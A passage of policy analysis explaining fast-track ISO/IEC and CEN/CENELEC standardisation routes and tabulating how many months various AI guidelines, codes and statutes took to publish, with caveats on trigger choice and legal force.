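ISO and IEC also have faster types of document. A technical specification needs the approval of two-thirds of a committee's participating members, and a publicly available specification (PAS) needs only a simple majority. Neither goes through the enquiry vote of all national bodies. A PAS lasts three years, and the committee can extend it once. After six years at most, it must be converted into another type of document or withdrawn.

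Car makers have used this route for automated driving. ISO published ISO/PAS 21448, on hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has failed, in January 2019, and replaced it with a full standard in June 2022. Engineers had a common text for those three and a half years, and the committee could learn from its use.

Under European law, only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so quick standards do not qualify. CEN and CENELEC therefore shortened the normal process, agreeing in October 2025 that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry vote was favourable.

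### How long each took

The table counts months from the event that most plausibly created the need for each text. It includes an amendment to a full standard and one statutory change for comparison.

| Instrument | Trigger | Published | Months | Legal force | Can it widen the law's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on the AI system definition | AI Act in force, August 2024 | Text February 2025, formal adoption July 2025 | 6 and 12 | None on courts | No |
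| EU code of practice for GPAI models | Same | 10 July 2025 | 11 | Voluntary | No |
| EU guidelines on GPAI models | Same | 18 July 2025 | 12 | None on courts | No |
| EU guidelines on high-risk classification | Same | Draft, 19 May 2026 | 22, not final | None | No |
| EU code on marking AI content | Same | 10 June 2026 | 22 | Voluntary | No |
| EU guidelines on transparency | Same | 20 July 2026 | 24 | None on courts | No, though some readings are generous |
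| NIST's generative AI profile | Executive order, October 2023 | 26 July 2024 | 9 | Voluntary; supports a defence in Texas | No |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Preview of Claude Code, February 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 11 | Voluntary | No AI statute to widen |
| FDA guidance on change plans for AI | Act of Congress, December 2022 | 4 December 2024 | 23 | Guidance doesn't bind; authorised plans limit their makers | No |
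| ISO/IEC amendment on generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Planned for March 2027 | 51 | Voluntary | No |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Grok images, December 2025 | 24 July 2026 | 7 | Binding | Yes |

Apart from the early release of the definition guidelines, the quickest entry is a statute. Even allowing for the bill that happened to be under way already, legislation does not always seem to be slower than guidance.

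The figures depend heavily on the choice of trigger. Singapore's framework took 38 months if counted from ChatGPT's release. The European figures mostly reflect when duties began, since the Commission had little reason to finish the transparency guidelines a year early, and nobody outside it knows when its staff started writing. A short guideline on one definition is also less work than a code covering topics from copyright to loss of control.

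Legal force and speed are also hard to separate. Companies and governments argue less about a text they are free to ignore, so NIST may have finished in nine months because its profile bound no one. Had the profile been binding, industry would have fought over each of its 200 actions, and the deadline would probably have slipped, though the table can't show by how much.

Publication dates also don't show whether a developer did anything differently. The AI Office could find out for the GPAI code, since it can now demand evidence from providers. A yearly account of which commitments the signatories had kept would be the first real data on whether a quick voluntary text changes what developers do.
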